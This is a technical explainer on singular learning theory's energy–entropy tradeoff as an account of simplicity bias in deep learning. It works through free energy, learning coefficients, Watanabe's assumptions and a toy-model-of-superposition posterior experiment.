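# Energy–entropy tradeoff as an explanation of simplicity bias in deep learning

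## What is the explanation, and what would it have to show?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to produce functions that are simple, in some stated sense, out of all those that fit the training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Many settings of the weights usually match the examples equally well but can give different outputs on other inputs. The energy–entropy tradeoff is one proposed explanation for why training still tends to end at a simple function.

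The proposal comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed with students and collaborators since around 2000. The rough idea is that Bayesian learning weighs two properties of a solution against each other. One is how well it fits the data (the energy, by analogy with physics), and the other is how many nearby settings of the weights fit almost as well (the entropy). Solutions with many such settings nearby have an advantage, so if those are also the simple solutions, Bayesian learning will tend to prefer simplicity.

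### The puzzle

A network generalises when it does well on examples outside its training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why it is surprising that large networks do this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. The network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then trained the same network in the same way with random training labels, which left no pattern to learn. It again reached 100% on the training images but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

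So the network can memorise pure noise, yet on real labels it does something better than memorise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n data points in d dimensions. This means that if we add a thousand deliberately mislabelled images to a correctly labelled training set, a large enough network has weights that fit every image. Those weights solve the original training problem perfectly but get the thousand extra images wrong. Many such bad solutions exist, and ordinary training somehow avoids them. Restoring both devices against overfitting raised the test score only from 85.75% to 89.05%, so those devices are not what rules the bad solutions out.

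Classical statistical learning theory is of little help here because it bounds the gap between training error and true error by the capacity of the model class, meaning how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary data. If the class can fit any labelling, the bound puts no useful limit on the gap. Something else must therefore select among the functions that fit, and many researchers have proposed a preference for simplicity. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe this preference as well documented, but it is not universal. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites evidence that networks start from a nearly linear function and add complexity during training, but also cites work in which researchers used unusual activation functions (the fixed nonlinear step inside each layer) to produce networks biased towards complexity.

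In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) question how much the appeal to simplicity explains. Classical theory had a theorem connecting the simplicity of a model class to good generalisation. Newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of an individual fitted function, such as its small weights or short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues think no theorem connects those properties to generalisation, and that the word "simplicity" is being used in place of one. Any account of simplicity bias, including this one, should therefore specify which property it means and show that this property explains generalisation.

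### Simple in what sense?

The most general measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal machine. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a small K, because a line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself. K also applies to functions, since a function with ten yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output can be written as a table of 1,024 bits. The function that always answers yes has a very short program, while a typical random table has none much shorter than the table.

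No algorithm can compute K in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file. K also depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes it by at most a constant, which matters little for very long strings, but *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that on finite data one could choose the programming language to match any notion of simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that any predictor someone actually builds must correspond to some computable description length, whatever K's merits as an ideal.

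Other measures are narrower and easier to work with. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates a network by a polynomial and measures complexity by the polynomial's degree. It argues that it is still hard to find a measure that is general, takes little compute on large networks and can serve as a training target. A claim that networks are biased toward simple functions is therefore incomplete without a stated measure of simplicity.

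### Loss, posterior and free energy

Singular learning theory starts instead from probability. Suppose a network takes in a picture and outputs a probability for each of ten classes. The loss on that picture is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01. Averaging this loss over the n training examples gives the empirical loss L_n. Averaging it over the true distribution, from which the examples were drawn, gives the population loss L. Only L_n is available during training, but L measures how well the network predicts new examples.

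A Bayesian does not search for a single best setting of the weights. She begins with a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over settings w that expresses which ones are plausible before any data come in, and then reweights each setting by how well it predicted the data. The result is the posterior:

p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n, where Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw

The factor exp(−n L_n(w)) is the product of the probabilities that setting w gave to the n correct answers. Dividing by Z_n makes the total probability equal one. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n.

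Free energy is useful because we can compute it for part of the weight space. Restricting the integral to a region U gives that region's free energy, F_n(U). The posterior probability of U is then exp(F_n − F_n(U)), so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability, by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of difference. When people say that the posterior "prefers" one region to another, they mean only that the first has higher posterior probability.

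A region can have low free energy because its loss is low or because its volume is large. The energy is the loss times the number of data points, n, and the entropy is the logarithm of the volume. Suppose region A takes up 10% of the prior and region B takes up 1%. If both fit equally well, A is ten times as probable as B. If B's loss is instead lower by 0.01 per data point, B's advantage in fit grows as exp(0.01 n) and cancels A's advantage in size at about 230 data points. The posterior favours A with less data than that and B with more.

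Kasetty and colleagues describe a tradeoff of the same form without mentioning volume. They add the bits needed to describe a hypothesis to the bits needed to describe the data with its help, so a more complex hypothesis shortens the total only once there is enough data. The idea that fit competes with complexity is therefore not unique to singular learning theory, which contributes a geometric measure of complexity.

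### The learning coefficient

The toy example gave each region a fixed volume. In a real network, the volume of weights that fit "about equally well" depends on how strictly one takes "about". Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, deal with this by tracking how the volume shrinks as the tolerance does. Pick a solution at which the population loss L has a local minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Watanabe's theory gives the form of V(ε) for small ε:

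V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, where "local" means that it describes the neighbourhood of one solution. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. With a smaller λ, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so more of it remains at any small tolerance. If two solutions have the same λ, the one with the larger m has more volume.

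For a single weight w between −1 and 1 with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. λ is smaller for w⁴ because the loss is flatter near its minimum, even though it still has only one minimum.

The loss w₁²w₂² on the square from −1 to 1 vanishes along both axes, so its two lines of perfect solutions cross at the origin. With δ = √ε, the loss is at most ε when |w₁w₂| ≤ δ. In the positive quarter of the square, every value of w₂ qualifies when w₁ is below δ, which gives an area of δ. For larger w₁, w₂ can be at most δ/w₁, and integrating this bound from w₁ = δ to 1 adds δ log(1/δ). The four quarters have a total area of 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)), which for small ε behaves like 2 ε^(1/2) (−log ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing, since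 near any other point on the axes the loss behaves like a single square, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

The table also includes an ordinary round bowl for comparison, and gives the share of the interval or square that lies within ε = 0.0001 of the minimum.

| Loss | Weights (d) | Share within 0.0001 | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1% | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 10% | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
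| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 0.008% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The crossed valley has about 700 times as much room as the bowl, with the same number of weights. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as an amount of information. When m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time an already small error is halved. This is half a bit for the loss w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

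In the table, λ equals d/2 for w² and for the bowl, as it does for every regular model, the kind that textbook statistics assumes. A model is regular if different weights always give different probability distributions and every small change in the weights changes the distribution to first order (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). Near its minimum the loss is then a bowl in all d directions, and each direction contributes a factor of √ε to the volume, giving ε^(d/2). Models that break either condition are singular. For these, λ is at most d/2 and often strictly less (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). A solution with λ below d/2 is degenerate, meaning that the weights can change in some directions with little or no change in loss.

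Neural networks are singular. Levine gives the example of a unit (one of the network's internal nodes) whose outgoing weights are all zero, so that its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Every network of a given design also shares certain symmetries. With the common ReLU activation, one can scale up the weights going into a unit and scale down the weights coming out by the same factor without changing the output. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet told Filan that symmetries of this sort are boring. They prove that the network is singular, but on their own they would not help to choose between solutions. The important fact is that some solutions are more degenerate than others. Murfet's example is a network with ten weights that has one solution where the loss looks like a sum of ten squares and another, slightly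 less accurate, where it looks like a sum of eight. The first has λ = 5 and the second λ = 4.

### The explanation and its three claims

In a regular model, every isolated minimum has λ = d/2, so solutions can differ in loss but not in degeneracy. In a neural network, λ varies across the weight space. For large n, the free energy of a region is roughly n times its lowest loss plus λ log n. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ therefore takes the larger share of the posterior, and at moderate n it can do so even if its fit is slightly worse. Bayesian learning thus applies a kind of Occam's razor within a single network, without an explicit penalty for complexity. Watanabe also proved that, for models able to represent the truth exactly, the expected error of predictions averaged over the posterior falls as λ/n, so a lower λ goes with better generalisation. According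 to Levine's summary, this is what the slogan that learning prefers simpler solutions means, with "simpler" referring to a smaller λ rather than fewer weights.

The λ/n result is a theorem of the kind that Sterkenburg and colleagues find lacking in other accounts, which counts in the theory's favour. But it covers averaged Bayesian predictions, and nobody trains large networks that way. Engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step to reduce the loss on a few randomly chosen examples, and finishes at a single setting of the weights. Proponents of the explanation generally acknowledge this limitation. They postulate that SGD ends up in roughly the regions where most of the posterior probability lies, and concede that nobody has proved it. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts what gradient descent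 selects. Murfet told Filan that he did not expect questions about the relation between the posterior and SGD to be settled soon.

For the tradeoff to explain simplicity bias, three separate claims all have to hold:

1. **The posterior claim.** The posterior favours low-λ solutions at the sample sizes in question.
2. **The simplicity claim.** Low-λ solutions are simple functions.
3. **The training claim.** Training picks what the posterior would.

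The posterior claim looks like the safest because theorems support it, but those theorems concern limits. The volume law holds as ε goes to zero, and the free energy formula holds as n goes to infinity. Real training sets are finite, so terms that become relatively negligible in the limit may still be large. Also, λ is a property of the population loss L, whereas memorising the training set only brings the training loss L_n to zero. A defender needs to show that the preference for small λ already holds for the amounts of data and numbers of weights used in practice.

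The simplicity claim is easy to overlook because the vocabulary already equates low λ with simplicity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a small λ as indicating "lower effective local complexity", and Lau and colleagues likewise call a network with lower λ simpler. This is fine as a definition, but then "the posterior prefers simple solutions" merely repeats the posterior claim, unless λ can be connected to a kind of simplicity that is defined independently. K, for example, is a property of a function alone, whereas λ is a property of a setting of the weights and also depends on the data distribution. Prompted by a critical post by Joar Skalse, Filan asked Murfet what we can learn from a low λ about things we cared about before we had heard of singular learning theory. If a low λ implied nothing about simplicity, the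 theory might still explain why Bayesian networks generalise, but simplicity bias would need some other explanation.

The strongest version of the training claim is that SGD from random starting points reaches each function with about the probability the posterior gives it. A weaker version is that SGD tends to favor the same solution as the posterior when more than one is available. Murfet thought the weaker version more tractable when the alternatives lie close together in weight space, such as two ways of accommodating one more feature of the data, one with lower λ and the other with lower loss. When two solutions lie far apart, which one training reaches depends on its whole path, which the posterior does not describe. It is also unclear what n means for SGD. In Bayesian inference, n is the number of data points seen so far, but a network may train on the same fixed data set many times,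 and no theorem yet relates the number of training steps to n.

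## How does a Bayesian posterior trade fit against degeneracy?

The claim about the posterior rests on Watanabe's free energy formula, which follows from the volume law in a few steps of calculus. These steps also show which quantities the short form, nL + λ log n, leaves out. Those quantities matter a good deal when n is small.

### From volume to free energy

Take a region U whose lowest population loss is L(w*), where w* is a single point or any member of a whole set of equally good points. To begin with, use the population loss L in place of the training loss L_n. The integral we need is

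Z_n(U) = ∫_U φ(w) exp(−n L(w)) dw

The exponential depends on w only through the loss, so we can sort the weights in U by how far their loss exceeds the minimum. Call this excess t, and let V(t) be the prior probability of all weights in U with an excess of at most t. This is a volume weighted by the prior, and for small t it follows the volume law, so V(t) ≈ c t^λ when m = 1. The weights with an excess between t and t + dt then have prior probability cλ t^(λ−1) dt, and for each of them the exponential equals exp(−n L(w*)) exp(−nt). Adding up these slices gives

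Z_n(U) ≈ exp(−n L(w*)) ∫ exp(−nt) cλ t^(λ−1) dt

For large n, the factor exp(−nt) makes everything except small t negligible, so it is safe to use the small-t law and to run the integral from zero to infinity. Now substitute s = nt. This pulls a factor n^(−λ) out of the integral and leaves ∫ s^(λ−1) exp(−s) ds, which is a fixed number, the gamma function Γ(λ). Since λΓ(λ) = Γ(λ+1), the result is

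Z_n(U) ≈ c Γ(λ+1) n^(−λ) exp(−n L(w*))

If m is larger than 1, the volume law has an extra factor (−log t)^(m−1). After the substitution this is (log n − log s)^(m−1), which for large n is close to (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression gives the free energy:

F_n(U) ≈ n L(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log(c Γ(λ+1))

The last term does not depend on n, and most authors write it as O(1), meaning a quantity that stays bounded as n grows.

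The real posterior contains the training loss L_n, which is noisy. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows why the noise does so little damage. For weights whose population loss exceeds the minimum by t, the training loss exceeds its value at w* by t − √(t/n) ξ, where ξ is a roughly Gaussian noise term that does not grow with n. Multiplying by n and substituting s = nt turns this into s − √s ξ. There is no n left in it, so the noise alters the constant and leaves the term λ log n alone. The final formula is

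F_n(U) = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here O_p(1) is a random term whose distribution converges as n grows, though the term does not shrink to zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) writes the remainder as vanishing, but Watanabe's theorem gives only convergence to a random variable. Two regions can therefore differ in free energy by an amount that persists however large n gets.

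The argument so far assumes the volume law. Proving it is the hard part, because the best-fitting weights can form curves that cross or come to a point, where no quadratic approximation works. Watanabe uses a theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964, which guarantees a change of coordinates that simplifies any such shape. In the new coordinates u, the excess loss is a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j), and the prior density, corrected for how the coordinate change stretches volume, is a product of powers u_j^(h_j) times a positive function. λ is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.

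This recipe reproduces the values already found for the crossed valley and the round bowl. The valley's loss, w₁²w₂², is already in the required form, with both k's equal to 1 and both h's equal to 0, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For the bowl, w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives a loss of u₁²(1 + u₂²) and a stretching factor of |u₁|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works out a harder case from a small neural network with three weights a, b and c, whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Here λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three weights.

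### Energy, entropy and temperature

The formula is easier to interpret if we compare it with V(1/n), the prior probability of the weights whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law, log V(1/n) is −λ log n + (m−1) log log n plus a constant. So up to a constant,

F_n(U) ≈ n L_n(w*) − log V(1/n)

The first term is the energy and log V(1/n) is the entropy. The tolerance is 1/n because the posterior weight of a setting with excess loss t falls off as exp(−nt), so settings with an excess loss much above 1/n contribute little. More data therefore tightens the tolerance and increases the advantage of a low λ.

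In physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The posterior has the same form, with the loss as the energy and n in place of 1/T, which is why people call n an inverse temperature. With few data points, the posterior is "hot" and spreads out, so a region's size strongly affects its probability. As n grows, the posterior "cools" and concentrates where the loss is lowest. The analogy is imperfect because cooling a physical system leaves its energies unchanged, while collecting more data also changes L_n.

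Raising the likelihood to a power β changes the temperature while keeping the data fixed, so the exponential becomes exp(−nβL_n). The integral above then gives an average of about λ/β for n times the excess loss. Watanabe proves that with β = 1/log n, the average of nL_n agrees with the free energy to leading order. This lets researchers estimate λ by sampling weights at that temperature and measuring how far the loss rises above its minimum.

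At the ordinary temperature, β = 1, the average excess energy is only about λ, which does not grow with n, so it cannot account for the λ log n term in the free energy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* shows that, for every n, the free energy equals the posterior average of nL_n plus the divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much the data have narrowed the range of plausible weights. Nearly all of λ log n is in the divergence, and it is smaller for degenerate solutions because they require less narrowing of the weights.

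The λ/n result for averaged Bayesian predictions comes from the same formula, nL + λ log n. The expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy when n goes up by one, which is about L + λ/n.

### What the theorem assumes

Watanabe proves the formula under the following conditions:

1. The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
2. The weights lie in a closed and bounded set with a well-behaved boundary, and some best-fitting setting lies in its interior.
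3. The prior is the product of a smooth positive function and an analytic one that may touch zero. (An analytic function is one that agrees with a power series near every point.)
4. The log-likelihood is analytic in the weights and has enough finite moments.
5. All best-fitting weights give the same probability distribution.
6. If f is the logarithm of the ratio between the best-fitting probability of an example and the probability that w gives it, the average of f² is at most a constant times the average of f for all w near the best fit.

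The sixth condition, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance, limits the noise term ξ near the best-fitting weights. It holds whenever the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly. Neural networks are not regular, so only exact representation can guarantee the condition, and no one expects a real network to represent the distribution of photographs or text exactly. When the model has neither property, the condition can fail, and the free energy then behaves differently.

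Other conditions of the theorem are also doubtful for real networks. ReLU units have a corner at zero, so the loss need not be analytic. If a classifier can get every input right and the labels contain no noise, its loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no best-fitting setting lies in the interior of the parameter space. The theorem alone therefore does not establish the tradeoff for the networks people train, though it may still hold in practice.

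The theorem covers the whole weight space, but explaining simplicity bias requires comparing regions within it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the space into finitely many regions, which it calls phases. Each phase has its own best point in its interior, and the theorem's conditions must hold in each phase separately. The formula then applies to each phase, and the phase with the lowest free energy has the most posterior mass.

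### Equal loss and unequal loss

The formula gives two different results, one for regions that fit equally well and one for regions that do not. People often conflate them by summarising the formula as "the posterior prefers degenerate solutions".

When regions A and B have the same loss, their energy terms cancel. If B has the lower learning coefficient and Δλ is the difference, the odds for B over A grow without limit, as a constant times n^Δλ apart from powers of log n. Jin (2026) proves a version of this in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* for an economic agent who learns by Bayes' rule. In his running example, a worker tries to explain a stalled career with two parameters, her ability and her circumstances. Zero ability explains the data whatever her circumstances, so this explanation is a line in parameter space, with λ = 1/2. The rival explanation is that her ability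 is positive and her circumstances exactly cancel it, which works only at a single point, with λ = 1. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but she ends up blaming her ability, at odds that grow like √n. A smooth positive prior changes these odds only by a constant factor.

How fast this happens depends on Δλ. If Δλ is 1/4, going from a hundred examples to a million multiplies the odds by just 10. If Δλ is 100, as it easily could be in a network with millions of weights, doubling the data multiplies the odds by about 10^30.

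But the equal-loss result is less relevant to simplicity bias than it seems. Both Watanabe and Jin, in his main theorem, assume that the best-fitting parameters all give the same distribution of outcomes, so the selection is between weight settings that make the same predictions on the kind of data the model sees. It can favour one way of computing a function over another, or determine how the network behaves on inputs that never occur in the data, but it cannot favour a simple function over a complex one that makes different predictions on ordinary inputs. Even if two such functions had exactly the same population loss, their total training losses would typically differ by a random amount of order √n, which is much larger than Δλ log n when n is large.

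For a choice between functions that really do predict differently, the case of unequal loss is usually the relevant one. Suppose A fits better by C per example, and B has the lower learning coefficient. The logarithm of the odds for B is then

Δλ log n − nC + k

where k collects the constants and we ignore any difference in multiplicity. Since n grows faster than log n, this expression eventually becomes negative whatever the values of Δλ and k. The degenerate region can have more posterior mass only up to some critical sample size. After that, the better-fitting region takes over for good.

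If we ignore k, the critical sample size solves n/log n = Δλ/C. Halving the gap in loss therefore somewhat more than doubles the amount of data needed for the posterior to favor the more accurate solution over the degenerate one. Chen and colleagues also derive a rule for several transitions in a row, again ignoring constants: each transition must reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before. As n grows, the posterior moves from crude, degenerate solutions to accurate, less degenerate ones. They also saw one such transition when they sampled the posterior of a very small network.

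The preference for degeneracy over accuracy is therefore temporary. With enough data, the posterior favors the solution with lower population loss, however small the improvement and however much greater the complexity, as measured by λ. If the tradeoff explains why networks learn simple functions that fit slightly worse, it does so only for a limited range of n.

### A worked example with two wells

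How good is the formula when n is not enormous? In a model with one weight we can do the integrals exactly and compare. Let the loss have two wells, far enough apart that we can treat them separately, and let the prior density be the same in both. With x as the distance from the bottom of each well, the losses are:

- **Well A:** 16x², so λ = 1/2.
- **Well B:** C + 4x⁴, so λ = 1/4. The constant C is the amount by which B fits worse.

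We again use the population loss, so there is no sampling noise. Integrating exp(−16nx²) over x gives √(π/16n), or about 0.443 n^(−1/2). Integrating exp(−4nx⁴) gives 2Γ(5/4)/(4n)^(1/4), or about 1.282 n^(−1/4), which we multiply by exp(−nC). The odds for B over A are the ratio of the two:

odds for B ≈ 2.89 n^(1/4) exp(−nC)

| n | C = 0 | C = 0.01 | C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
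| 18 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 0.0004 |
| 244 | 11.4 | 1.0 | below 10^−9 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 0.0007 | below 10^−40 |

With C = 0, the odds for B keep growing slowly. With C = 0.01, they peak at about 5 at n = 25 and fall to one near n = 244. With C = 0.1, they fall to one near n = 18.

Keeping only the two leading terms, nL and λ log n, amounts to replacing the constant 2.89 with 1. For C = 0.01, the equation n/log n = 25 then puts the critical sample size near 120, about half the true value. For C = 0.1, the equation is n/log n = 2.5, which has no solution because n/log n never falls below e ≈ 2.72 for n above 1. In this case the leading terms alone would put A ahead at every sample size, when B is ahead until n is about 18.

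The constant matters a lot at these sample sizes. It adds log 2.89 ≈ 1.06 to the log odds for B, while the difference in λ adds ¼ log n, which is smaller until n reaches about 70. Below that, B's advantage in volume comes mostly from how steep the two wells happen to be.

The constant happens to favour B here, but it could just as easily favour A. If we make B's walls a million times steeper, so that its loss is C + 4,000,000x⁴, λ is still 1/4. But even with C = 0, where both wells fit perfectly and B is more degenerate, A has more posterior mass until there are about 14,000 examples.

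We could calculate the constant in this example. In a neural network, it depends on the prior, the shape of the loss around each solution and the noise in the data. Chen and colleagues write that these terms are not well understood, and for their own predictions they assume that the prior contributes most. We can therefore use λ to determine which of two solutions with equal loss has the lower free energy with enough data, but not how much data is needed.

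### The Occam factor and the trouble with the Hessian

The idea that volume penalizes complexity is older than singular learning theory. Jin credits the Bayesian form of Occam's razor, which compares whole models, to two 1992 papers, one by Jefferys and Berger and one by MacKay. A model with many adjustable parameters spreads its prior over many possibilities, and only a small fraction of that prior fits the data. The probability the model assigns to the data is roughly its best-fit likelihood multiplied by this fraction, which statisticians call the Occam factor. In 1997 Balasubramanian connected this model comparison with statistical mechanics.

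For regular models, the usual way to calculate the factor is the Laplace approximation. It replaces the loss near a minimum with a quadratic bowl, whose curvature comes from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The integral over the bowl is easy and gives

F_n ≈ n L(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H + constants

The first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, which Schwarz proposed in 1978 for choosing between models. The term (d/2) log n is the same for two minima of the same model, so comparing them depends only on the loss, the Hessian and the prior density.

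In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018), Zhang, Saxe and colleagues built a theory of neural networks on this approximation. They defined the entropy of a minimum as minus half the average logarithm of the Hessian's eigenvalues. These eigenvalues measure the curvature in each direction, so a wide minimum has high entropy. The number of weights divided by the number of data points plays the role of temperature. They concluded that a wide minimum can be better than a deeper but narrow one when data are scarce relative to weights, and they argued that the noise in SGD pushes training towards wide minima.

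This is close to the explanation we have been discussing, and it has the same central problem that led Watanabe to algebraic geometry. If any eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity and the entropy is infinite. In well B, for example, the second derivative of 4x⁴ is zero at the minimum, so the Laplace approximation gives the well an infinite volume, when the correct value is 1.28 n^(−1/4). For this reason, Chen and colleagues argue that the 2018 theory misapplies the Laplace approximation, and they present the free energy formula as the correct form of the energy–entropy tradeoff. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes the formula as a far-reaching generalisation of Laplace's method that still works when the minimum is not unique or is flatter than a quadratic.

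Zhang, Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption of non-zero eigenvalues may fail in networks with more weights than training data. Their own test network had 1,320 weights and 500 training images. They suggested counting only the large, positive eigenvalues, and said the argument would still hold qualitatively.

Discarding the zero eigenvalues partly works in the mildest singular case, where the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the others. There λ is half the number of curved directions, so counting the non-zero eigenvalues gives the right answer, and Chen and colleagues note that methods similar to Balasubramanian's are enough to derive the formula. The remedy fails for well B, because discarding its only eigenvalue, which is zero, would leave nothing to measure the well's width with. It also fails where two valleys cross, as at the origin of w₁²w₂², because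 every second derivative is zero there.

The objection is mathematically correct, but the question Zhang, Saxe and colleagues asked still has some merit. They let the number of weights and the number of data points grow together at a fixed ratio, because image classifiers at the time had around a hundred million weights and ten million training images. Watanabe's theorem keeps the network fixed and lets the data grow without limit. Terms that stay bounded in his limit can grow with the size of the network in theirs. The Hessian term, for example, is a sum over all the weights, so with ten weights per data point it can be as large as the energy.

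## Does the tradeoff hold at realistic sample sizes?

When n is small, the constants that the short formula leaves out can decide the outcome, and they are very hard to calculate for a real neural network. One can instead sample a network's posterior and see where it switches from one solution to another. Chen and colleagues did this with a network of 18 weights, and the formula did fairly well, but the switch came at more than 30 examples per weight. The image classifier that Zhang and colleagues used to pose the puzzle had about 33 weights per training image, so it is far from clear that the result carries over.

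### A switch between two polygons

The network is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has internal dimensions. It takes in six numbers, compresses them to two and outputs an estimate of the original six. In each input, one number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a 2×6 matrix and b is a vector of six biases, so the network has 18 parameters.

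Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. In good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The 6-gon has an arrow for every input, but neighbouring arrows interfere with each other, so it reconstructs all six inputs imperfectly. The 5-gon spaces five arrows more widely and reconstructs those inputs better, but it always outputs zero for the sixth. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the output for the sixth input is always 1/12. Chen and colleagues derived the loss and the learning coefficient of each solution:

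| Solution | λ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

We can get these values of λ by counting the directions in which the loss is quadratic near each solution. The loss is flat in the other directions, so λ is half that count. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 quadratic directions out of 18. The 5-gon has three more flat directions, which leaves 14 quadratic ones, because the sixth arrow's two coordinates can change slightly and its bias can take any sufficiently negative value while the corresponding output stays at zero.

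The 5-gon is therefore more degenerate than the 6-gon but less accurate. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the formula predicts that it will not be the preferred solution at any sample size.

Chen and colleagues put a standard normal prior on every weight and sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which follows gradients to make long moves through weight space. For each n, they drew ten datasets, ran six chains on each and kept 3,000 samples per dataset. They then classified each sample by counting the corners of the polygon around its arrows and the number of positive biases. Because this misclassifies some samples, they also grouped similar samples and inspected the groups by eye.

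The formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon near n = 600, and the observed switch came between 600 and 700. With somewhat less data, the posterior favoured the 5-gon even though its loss was over 40% higher than the 6-gon's, as the tradeoff predicts. Versions with four and five inputs also behaved as expected. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss, and the posterior favoured it at every n. With five, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. As the formula implied, it never favoured a variant with lower loss than the 4-gon but higher λ.

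The evidence comes from experiments with roughly 400 to 1,000 examples. Below about 400, samples lie further from the known solutions, and other solutions with higher loss begin to appear. Chen and colleagues doubt that the formula describes the posterior well at those sizes, and they warn against reading much into any agreement there. At n = 4,000 the sampler failed because most chains started in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it.

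### How close was the prediction?

Using only the two leading terms, the switch occurs where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, or 1.5/0.02055. This gives n ≈ 445, well below the observed range. Chen and colleagues got 601 by adding a constant for the prior. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases than the 5-gon, so a normal prior centred at zero gives it a lower density, which adds 2.75 to its free energy.

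There is also a problem with a factor of one half. Chen and colleagues define the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), where f(x) is the network's output, but their L is the average of ‖x − f(x)‖² without the half. If the sampler used the probability as they define it, the energy gap between the polygons is only half as large, and both predictions more than double:

| Terms in the formula | Switch with the gap in L | Switch with half that gap |
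|---|---|---|
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss, λ and prior | 601 | 1,316 |

With the half included, the switch would happen at 650 only if the remaining constants favoured the 6-gon by about 3, but the prior term favours the 5-gon by 2.75.

The free energies contain other constants of this size. In the Laplace approximation, each curved direction contributes a factor of √(2π) to the volume. The 6-gon has three more curved directions than the 5-gon, which lowers its free energy by 1.5 log 2π ≈ 2.76 relative to the 5-gon's and almost exactly cancels the prior term. The curvatures and the size of the 5-gon's flat region matter too. The prediction of 601 leaves all of these out, so its close agreement with the experiment is partly luck.

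Random variation between datasets is also large. The difference between the two polygons' losses on a single example, calculated from their outputs, has a standard deviation of about 0.17. Over 600 examples, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 0.17 × √600 ≈ 4. Near the switch, each additional example changes the log odds by only about 0.018 (using the gap in L), so the switch can easily move by 200 examples or more from one dataset to another. Averaging ten datasets still leaves an uncertainty of around 75 examples. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence for 601 over 445, though 1,316 is clearly too high.

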